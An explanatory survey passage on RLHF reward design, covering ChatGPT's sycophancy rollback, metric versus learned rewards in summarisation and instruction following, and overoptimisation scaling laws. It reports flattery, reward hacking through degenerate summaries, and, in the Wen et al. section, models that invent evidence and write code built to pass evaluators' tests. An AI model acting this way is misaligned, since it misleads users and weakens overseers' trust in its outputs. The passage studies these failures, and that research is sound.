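OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It then removed the update by restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o over about 24 hours, starting on 28 April. The company described the restored version as more balanced. The rollback ended the immediate problem but did not make the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data any safer to use in the next update.

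OpenAI promised to test later models for sycophancy before launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release, even if users in trials like the model. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to invite some users to try certain models early. It announced these measures on 2 May, when it was too early to measure their effect.

Another approach is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a score for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreeing replies keeps their share at 20%. They did not test this minimal penalty in training, so it is unknown whether it preserves more of the model's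 helpfulness than a cruder one.

The penalty for agreeing with the user should apply only when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right. Training therefore needs to detect both the user's mistakes and the model's agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out an objection. The model could learn to endorse a mistake in ways the detector misses.

Developers can also change the training data. Ouyang and colleagues thought collecting prompts with false premises would greatly reduce answers like the one about socks. Who gives the ratings may matter too. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own message, and someone who believes a false claim is likely to prefer a reply that supports it. A labeller who did not write the message may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who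 wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from others, but have not tested this.

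## Direct comparisons of metric rewards and human-trained rewards

Both sources of reward have caused problems, such as summaries that broke off mid-sentence after training on ROUGE and flattery after training on users' approval. An experiment has to use both on the same task to show which works better. Two studies of summarisation, from 2019 and 2020, found that rewards learned from people worked clearly better. A 2025 study of general instruction following found that BLEU did almost as well as a reward model.

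### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used existing ratings of summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had its reference summary and four machine-written ones, two of them from models by Paulus and colleagues. Five crowdworkers had rated the overall quality of every summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1.

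For individual summaries, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the average rating, and the best version of BLEU reached 0.32. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries rated good by ROUGE-L met that standard.

They then trained a reward model on the ratings. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, turned the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small network turned those lists into a score. On summaries held out from training, the score's correlation with the ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries the model identified as good really were. The correlation was lower without BERT or without the ratings. A reward model with a simpler text encoder reached 0.32, and BERT without the ratings, used to measure similarity to the reference, reached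 0.31.

To test the learned reward in training, Böhm and colleagues took a system that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them. Its designers had trained the selecting part with ROUGE as the reward. Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with the learned reward and left the rephrasing part unchanged. Three people then rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

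| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The difference in ratings was significant (p = 0.006) even with so few articles. Repetition explained part of the difference. Six of the ROUGE-trained system's 20 summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the system trained on the learned reward. Both systems made factual errors when rephrasing. One article said that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time after Mayweather turned up late, but a summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

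Another test in the same study had a larger gap but was a weaker comparison. A system that only extracts sentences, trained on the learned reward, averaged 2.52, against 1.66 for an extracting version of the ROUGE-trained system. The two systems had different designs, and the one trained on the learned reward also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences. Labellers in other studies have liked those sentences very much, so the bonus may account for some of the gap.

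### OpenAI's summarisation study

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected far more data. They also put more work into the labels, because Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had ended up with a model that mostly copied. New labellers went through paid training and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

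Labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Across all the training data, labellers' estimated agreement with researchers was 73%.

A reward model was trained on these comparisons, and the summariser was then trained to maximise its score, using PPO with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own summaries for 61% of posts, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. With 6.7 billion parameters, the model trained with human feedback reached about 70%. On a seven-point scale, its summaries received the top mark 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the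 same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

The models trained on human feedback also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the labellers' choices that can be written as

P(a preferred to b) = σ( s_a − s_b + c × log(length of a / length of b) )

where s_a and s_b measure the general quality of the two policies, and c measures how much labellers favour length. With equal lengths, the last term is zero. Under this correction, the larger model's preference rate fell to about 65%, so it still beat the human-written summaries. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model.

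Copying did not explain the result this time, since about 46% of the word pairs in the larger model's summaries followed the wording of the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. The training also helped the model summarise news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise. It scored 5.25 out of 7 on these articles, while a supervised model trained on Reddit scored 4.41 and one trained on the news summaries scored 5.40.

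Labellers once again rated the first three sentences of a news article above the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54. The researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which this preference was strongest. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. Ten contained information not in the article. The labellers' choices were mostly reasonable, which weakens the suspicion that earlier labellers took shortcuts. The flaws in the reference summaries also count against ROUGE, which rewards similarity to them.

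Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. A fair test of supervised training would have needed them to spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate, but the researchers could not afford this, so their supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users. The study shows that human feedback beat imitation of ordinary users, but it did not test whether skilled labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

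### ROUGE and the reward model on the same summaries

The same study measured how often different scores ranked the summary that a labeller preferred above the other one. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so the test resembles the comparisons a reward is used for in training.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
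| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Supervised model for news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. ROUGE agreed with labellers barely more often than a rule that always picks the longer summary, and on news articles it agreed less often than that rule.

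ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences between summaries by the human-feedback model no better than chance. The model was not trained on ROUGE, so it cannot have learned to exploit ROUGE's flaws. These pairs were also harder for labellers, whose agreement with each other fell by about ten points. ROUGE probably did badly because the model seldom makes gross errors that change the number of matching words, and ROUGE does not measure the remaining differences, so a reward of this kind becomes less useful as the policy improves.

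The reward model could also detect swapped roles, an error that overlap metrics miss. When Stiennon and colleagues switched who did what in a summary, as in "the gunman killed police", the larger reward model gave the original the higher score 97% of the time. It did worse on other tests, preferring a post's title to the same title written twice in only 58% of cases. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 66% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher if it ended with an irrelevant "What should I do?". Most of its training posts were about relationships, where such a question is common.

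### Stronger selection and longer training

Agreement on pairs does not show what happens when a policy searches for high scores. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-N. For each post, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from the supervised 1.3-billion-parameter model and picked the one scored highest by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. Labellers then compared that summary with the reference.

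In best-of-N selection, quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. The researchers used every score to choose among the same model's outputs, without further training, so this is the study's cleanest evidence that the reward itself made the difference. They did not train a summariser on ROUGE with PPO, so the study does not compare policies trained on the two kinds of reward. ROUGE also had an advantage it would lack in practice, because it needs a reference summary for every post and new posts would not have one.

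Optimizing too strongly against a reward model also made summaries worse. The researchers ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, using an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as much data. Moderate optimization improved the summaries, but with weaker penalties, the predicted preference kept rising while labellers' actual preference fell.

The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, whereas the study's final models stayed between 14 and 18. It used one bizarre formula for every post. For a complaint about an unrepaired fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a list of negative effects and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, a job search and a gymnastics hobby followed nearly the same pattern. The summaries still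 conveyed the rough gist of each post, which ROUGE-trained fragments often did not, but no labeller would have preferred them.

### Six tasks with pretrained models

By 2022, researchers could start from language models that already wrote fluently, which might have made metric rewards safer. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) released the software library RL4LMs and a benchmark of six tasks, including summarisation, translation and describing a table's contents. They trained small pretrained models of up to 220 million parameters on one automatic reward at a time.

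Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning scored best on the automatic metrics for all six tasks. The researchers also collected human ratings for four of the tasks, and on two of them people rated the purely supervised model above the model trained further with PPO. Higher metric scores were therefore not a reliable sign of better text, even with a modern starting model.

Results still depended on the starting model. One task was to write a sentence using a given set of words, which the pretrained model could hardly do. Without a supervised stage, the policy learned through reinforcement learning to repeat parts of the input. The KL penalty made this worse by keeping the policy close to the pretrained model, which wrote nonsense on this task. When reinforcement learning started from a supervised model instead, the penalty pulled the policy towards sensible sentences.

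The study also addressed whether it is better to collect more judgements or more examples, which OpenAI could not afford to test. The task was to continue a film review positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. A policy whose classifier was trained on 10% of the available labels scored 0.598 for positive sentiment, against 0.539 for supervised training. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that a learned reward beat supervised training that used five times as much data. But judging whether a review is positive is much easier than judging a summary, and the final score came from another sentiment classifier, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

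### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU on answering a wide range of user requests, the kind of task for which developers normally use reward models. They began with Chatbot Arena users' votes between pairs of answers. There were no reference answers, so the researchers had several strong models write some.

With five references per prompt, BLEU scored the user's chosen answer higher in 74.2% of cases. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's choice in 65.1% of cases, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters did so in 76.7%. The paper reports two figures for a 27-billion-parameter model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the detailed results, so BLEU trailed it by 1.4 to 3.4 points. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the test could barely distinguish BLEU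 from the larger model.

This is much better than ROUGE's 50–58% in OpenAI's study, but the tests are not equivalent. Answers from two different chatbots often differ visibly in quality, and one may ignore part of the request. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the better answer shared the two language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. Two answers from one model usually differ less.

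The training experiment is therefore more informative. Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU against one reference or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. They trained on 5,000 prompts for which the starting model's answers had especially low BLEU scores. People wrote about half of the references in the larger collection, and language models wrote the rest. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the results on four benchmarks. The table shows average scores out of 100.

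| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Most early BLEU experiments lacked a control like the random rewards. Training with random rewards gained one point on the larger Qwen model and lost four on the smaller one, so BLEU's gains came from what it measured.

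On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model. BLEU was further behind on the smaller Qwen model and slightly ahead on Llama, which had first had supervised training on 50,000 examples. Supervised training is a stronger alternative than the study's headline suggests. It came out ahead on Llama after one pass through the data, and with as many steps as GRPO took, it also beat BLEU on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found the same in translation.

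BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute than a reward model and required no preference data. But someone still has to supply the references. If a developer collects them from a stronger language model, training relies on what that model learned about people's preferences, probably in part from human feedback. Human preferences therefore still influence training in this experiment, even without a reward model.

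### Human preferences and factual accuracy

Because a language model judged the benchmarks, Chang and colleagues also had two people compare the answers that the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave to 120 prompts. Both people were co-authors, but they did not know which model had written each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

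"At least as good" includes ties, which makes the second figure look better than it is. The reward-model version won outright in the remaining 47.5% of cases, so if the second annotator called more than 5% of the pairs a tie, it won more often than the BLEU version. The two annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference. The evaluation rules out an obvious collapse in quality like the one Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE, but it is too small to show that the models are equally good.

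Before showing annotators the answers, Chang and colleagues deleted opening phrases that would have revealed the model. The BLEU-trained version began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the phrase. The reward-model version began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". Neither habit can have come from the references, and the researchers think GRPO amplified slight tendencies already present in the starting model.

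They measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. The score depends on the share of claims the results support and on whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Question set | Supervised (one pass) | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, 200 short questions | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
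| LongFact, 100 questions needing long answers | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, 100 history questions | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU's leads of two to four points are plausible, because repeating the names, dates and numbers in a good reference raises both BLEU and factual accuracy. But VeriScore is noisy and does not check whether the answer is right. Asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, and each gave a different wrong date of birth. In the BLEU-trained model's answer, VeriScore accepted one claim that Tanaka lived through the Great Depression and rejected another that was nearly the same.

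### Follow-up experiments

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei also tested a BLEU reward with GRPO. They compared it with a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, using 10,000 prompts drawn at random from a collection in which GPT-4o-mini had written every reference. BLEU again improved the models far more than random rewards did, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did not come as close to the reward model as in the earlier study. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the last column gives BLEU's gain as a share of the reward model's gain.

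| Study and starting model | Before training | BLEU | Reward model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 89% |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 61% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 31.6 | 37.3 | 78% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 74% |

The studies mostly agree when seen this way. BLEU achieved 60% to 90% of the reward model's gain, and its best result was the near-tie on the 7-billion-parameter model. In the Huawei experiments, one pass of supervised training on the same 10,000 prompts also beat BLEU, by 36.3 to 31.6 on the larger model.

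Jiang and colleagues then designed a better reference-based reward. A language model picks out the main points of each reference and a few keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the text. For every point, the reward finds the longest series of keywords that the output and the reference share in the same order:

score = (length of the shared series) / (number of keywords found in the reference or the output, whichever is larger)

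If the keywords for a point are "Yangtze", "2003" and "extinct", an answer that uses only the first and last, in that order, scores 2/3. The keyword score ignores the rest of the wording, so it penalizes correct paraphrases much less than BLEU does. Short programs, also written by the language model, check the answer's length and formatting. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8 when trained with this reward, 2.5 points more than with the reward model. A formula that checks answers for the important parts of a reference can therefore beat a reward trained on human preferences, at least when automatic judges score the answers.

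Another experiment found strong evidence against using overlap metrics as rewards. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) again used GRPO, to train models that had already learned to follow instructions. The prompts included questions from Reddit and requests for longer writing. The paper compared ROUGE-L with BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, and with two rewards trained on quality judgements. One was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters. The other, PrefBERT, has 150 million and predicts a quality rating from an answer and its reference. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

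| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 3.79 |

Both models got worse when trained with either automatic metric and improved with either trained reward. Human raters also preferred the answers of models trained with PrefBERT to those of models trained with the metrics. They found the answers produced by training with the general reward model too wordy, which GPT-4 had apparently not penalized. Yapei Chang, who was first author on *BLEUBERI*, also worked on this study, so a prejudice against metrics is unlikely to explain the contrast.

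### Explaining the different results

The choice of metric does not explain why Li and colleagues saw a loss where Chang and colleagues saw a gain. Both teams also tried BERTScore as the reward, which raised the score of Chang and colleagues' model from 34.3 to 44.2 but lowered the scores of both of Li and colleagues' models. The choice of metric can still affect results. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) tested BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE on questions about speech, and BLEU gave the best average across metrics.

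A better explanation is how good the references were compared with the policy's own output. Li and colleagues also tried supervised training on their references, and the larger model's rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59. The references, which included Reddit comments and the output of an older OpenAI model, were apparently worse than what the model could already write, so any reward for resembling them would make its output worse. In *BLEUBERI*, supervised training on the references improved every model, so resembling them was a reasonable goal. This explanation also fits the older summarisation experiments, where the references omitted key points and labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

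References from a stronger model are not always better, however. BLEU did match Arena users' choices less often with references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model (60.9%), than with those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (more than 72%). But in training, references from Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well as Claude's, with benchmark averages of 41.9 and 42.4. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-ranked of the models on Chatbot Arena, gave 34.6, practically no improvement.

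The length of the references may be the reason. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training. Under BLEU's brevity penalty, a 512-token answer keeps about 73% of its score against a 670-token reference, and a 300-token answer keeps 29%. The reward then depends heavily on length and much less on content. Claude's references averaged 300 tokens, so an answer of normal length lost little.

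The starting models also had obvious faults that BLEU could correct. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet gone through instruction training, produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with a fragment of Korean. An answer about bio-energy would share more words with almost any sensible reference. Choosing prompts with low initial BLEU scores made such cases more common and greatly affected the results. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. The Huawei team used random prompts, which may be why BLEU did less well there. The reward model was much less sensitive to the choice of prompts.

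Training on BLEU is probably better for making a poor assistant decent than for improving a good one. This would also explain why ROUGE stopped matching labellers' choices on the outputs of OpenAI's trained summariser. But the evidence comes from different tasks and models, and nobody has trained the same model on BLEU from several starting points with the same references.

The strength of the reward model also matters. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons on the task they were training for, and many of these compared outputs from earlier versions of their policy. *BLEUBERI* used a general reward model that other researchers had trained on existing preference data. A reward model built for *BLEUBERI*'s prompts and updated during training might have widened the gap.

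Similarity to a reference can also be the wrong goal. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model reconstructs a text from another model's internal activity. Training it to prefer reconstructions with high BERTScores slightly lowered its accuracy on questions about the source text. Training it on a language model's judgements of the content raised accuracy substantially, even though BERTScore fell.

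BLEU works particularly poorly for mathematics, because "x = 1/2" and "the answer is 0.5" have the same meaning but almost no n-grams in common. In Chang and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes, BLEU matched users' choices poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Their training prompts were mostly writing tasks, which avoided the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested the trained models on mathematics and found little sign of harm. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 54.0 to 59.9 after BLEU training, but random rewards raised it to 59.7, so the gain cannot be attributed to BLEU.

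Finally, the BLEU experiments were short. Chang and colleagues' policy generated about 40,000 answers in its main training run, eight for each of 5,000 prompts, while OpenAI's summarisers each generated a million summaries. A policy needs time to start producing text that scores well but reads badly, and 40,000 answers may be too few when the model starts out fluent. Chang and colleagues say they did not explore training time, so it is unknown whether BLEU's results would hold up with longer training or whether the fragments seen in earlier experiments would return.

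## Experiments that increase the optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is the influence a reward has on a model's output. It increases when training lasts longer, the KL penalty is weaker, or best-of-N has more samples to choose from. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, moderate pressure improved the summaries, but strong pressure made them much worse. Overoptimisation is the harmful stage, in which the proxy reward (the measurable stand-in for quality) keeps rising while true quality falls.

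### How selection favours errors

An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward overestimates its quality. In a random sample, overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out, so rewards can match human ratings on average. They don't cancel out among the highest-scoring outputs, because an output whose quality is underestimated rarely scores highest.

Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds independent noise with the same spread. Best-of-16 then returns an output with an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for noise of this kind:

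expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × V / (V + V_noise)

where V is the variance of quality and V_noise is the variance of the noise. Here both are 1, so half of any score above the average is error. The other half is real, which means that stronger selection still improves the output.

Rare but large errors have a different effect. Suppose another proxy measures quality perfectly for 999 outputs in 1,000 and gives the remaining one, which is of average quality, a score of 10. Its correlation with quality is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the noisy proxy, so it looks like the better measure. A test on 500 outputs would have a 61% chance of including no overrated outputs.

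| N | Noisy proxy: score | Noisy proxy: quality | Rare large errors: score | Rare large errors: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy with rare errors gives better results up to N = 100 samples. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, in which case an overrated output is always selected. With 10,000 samples, at least one overrated output is almost certain, and selection no longer has any benefit.

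### Scaling laws with a synthetic judge

Measuring this effect with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a neural network instead. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. For each pair of outputs, the researchers labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

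They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own values of a and b. A larger a makes the gain rise faster, and a larger b makes it reverse sooner. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance. As an illustration, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching this peak takes roughly 1,400 samples. Halving b doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs, but reaching that peak would take about 200 billion samples, so best-of-N would keep improving at any practical N.

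For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope approaches infinity.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000. It then predicted the results well in a new experiment with N up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were safer to optimise against. As their size grew, the coefficient b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to proxies misjudging unfamiliar kinds of text. Simple noise can't explain the decline, because under the noise rule above, quality lags behind the score but never falls.

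Training reward models on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b did not change as regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not help.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered more. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

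### The amount of preference data

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They model responses as having normally distributed quality and prove that, whatever the training method,

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. When there are few comparisons, their number limits the gain, and moving the policy further only adds risk. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring p and the small constants, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles the useful allowance but raises the attainable gain by only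 about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best result from best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M itself explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

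Neither study can show how far people would agree with the results. Gao and colleagues built the judge and the proxies from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, but did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Both studies also treat the judge as correct by definition. If the judge gives higher scores to confident falsehoods, a policy that learns to write them counts as an improvement.

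### When the labeller is wrong

A reward model can give the wrong reward because it mispredicts what a labeller would say, or because the labeller fails to recognise the right answer. A better reward model reduces only the first kind of error. It may even make the labeller's mistakes easier to exploit, because it predicts them more accurately.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the gap between labellers' judgements and the truth on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

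The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check a program with a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and human judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

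People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after this training. Thirty-five readers had the full passage and three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
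|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs' accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward model, readers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the result.

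After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they did not put in less effort.

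Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This control suggests that the flawed rewards, not PPO itself, caused the problem.

### A dispute over the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the policy for the reading task received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened stories as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, so training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the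 arguments.

The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model. In the original setup, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The critics then used a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and required an argument before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement.

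Wen and colleagues replied, in a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many developers shorten inputs to save computation. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text. That is a reasonable defence of withholding it from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why they also withheld it from the policy, since a developer would normally let a model read the story it has to answer questions about.

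People did make more mistakes in the reading experiment, but the criticism means that this result shows what happens when neither the policy nor the reward can distinguish true from false, which is not typical of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three setups. In programming, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore better evidence for the original claim, although only ten people judged the programs. The flattery in ChatGPT, described earlier, shows that user approval can also mislead developers outside the laboratory.

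### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty often prevents severe training failures. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained not to overrate unfamiliar outputs. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, but a penalty weight of just 0.0001 prevented this.

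It is less clear whether the penalty does more than stop training early. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as ending the run sooner would have. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

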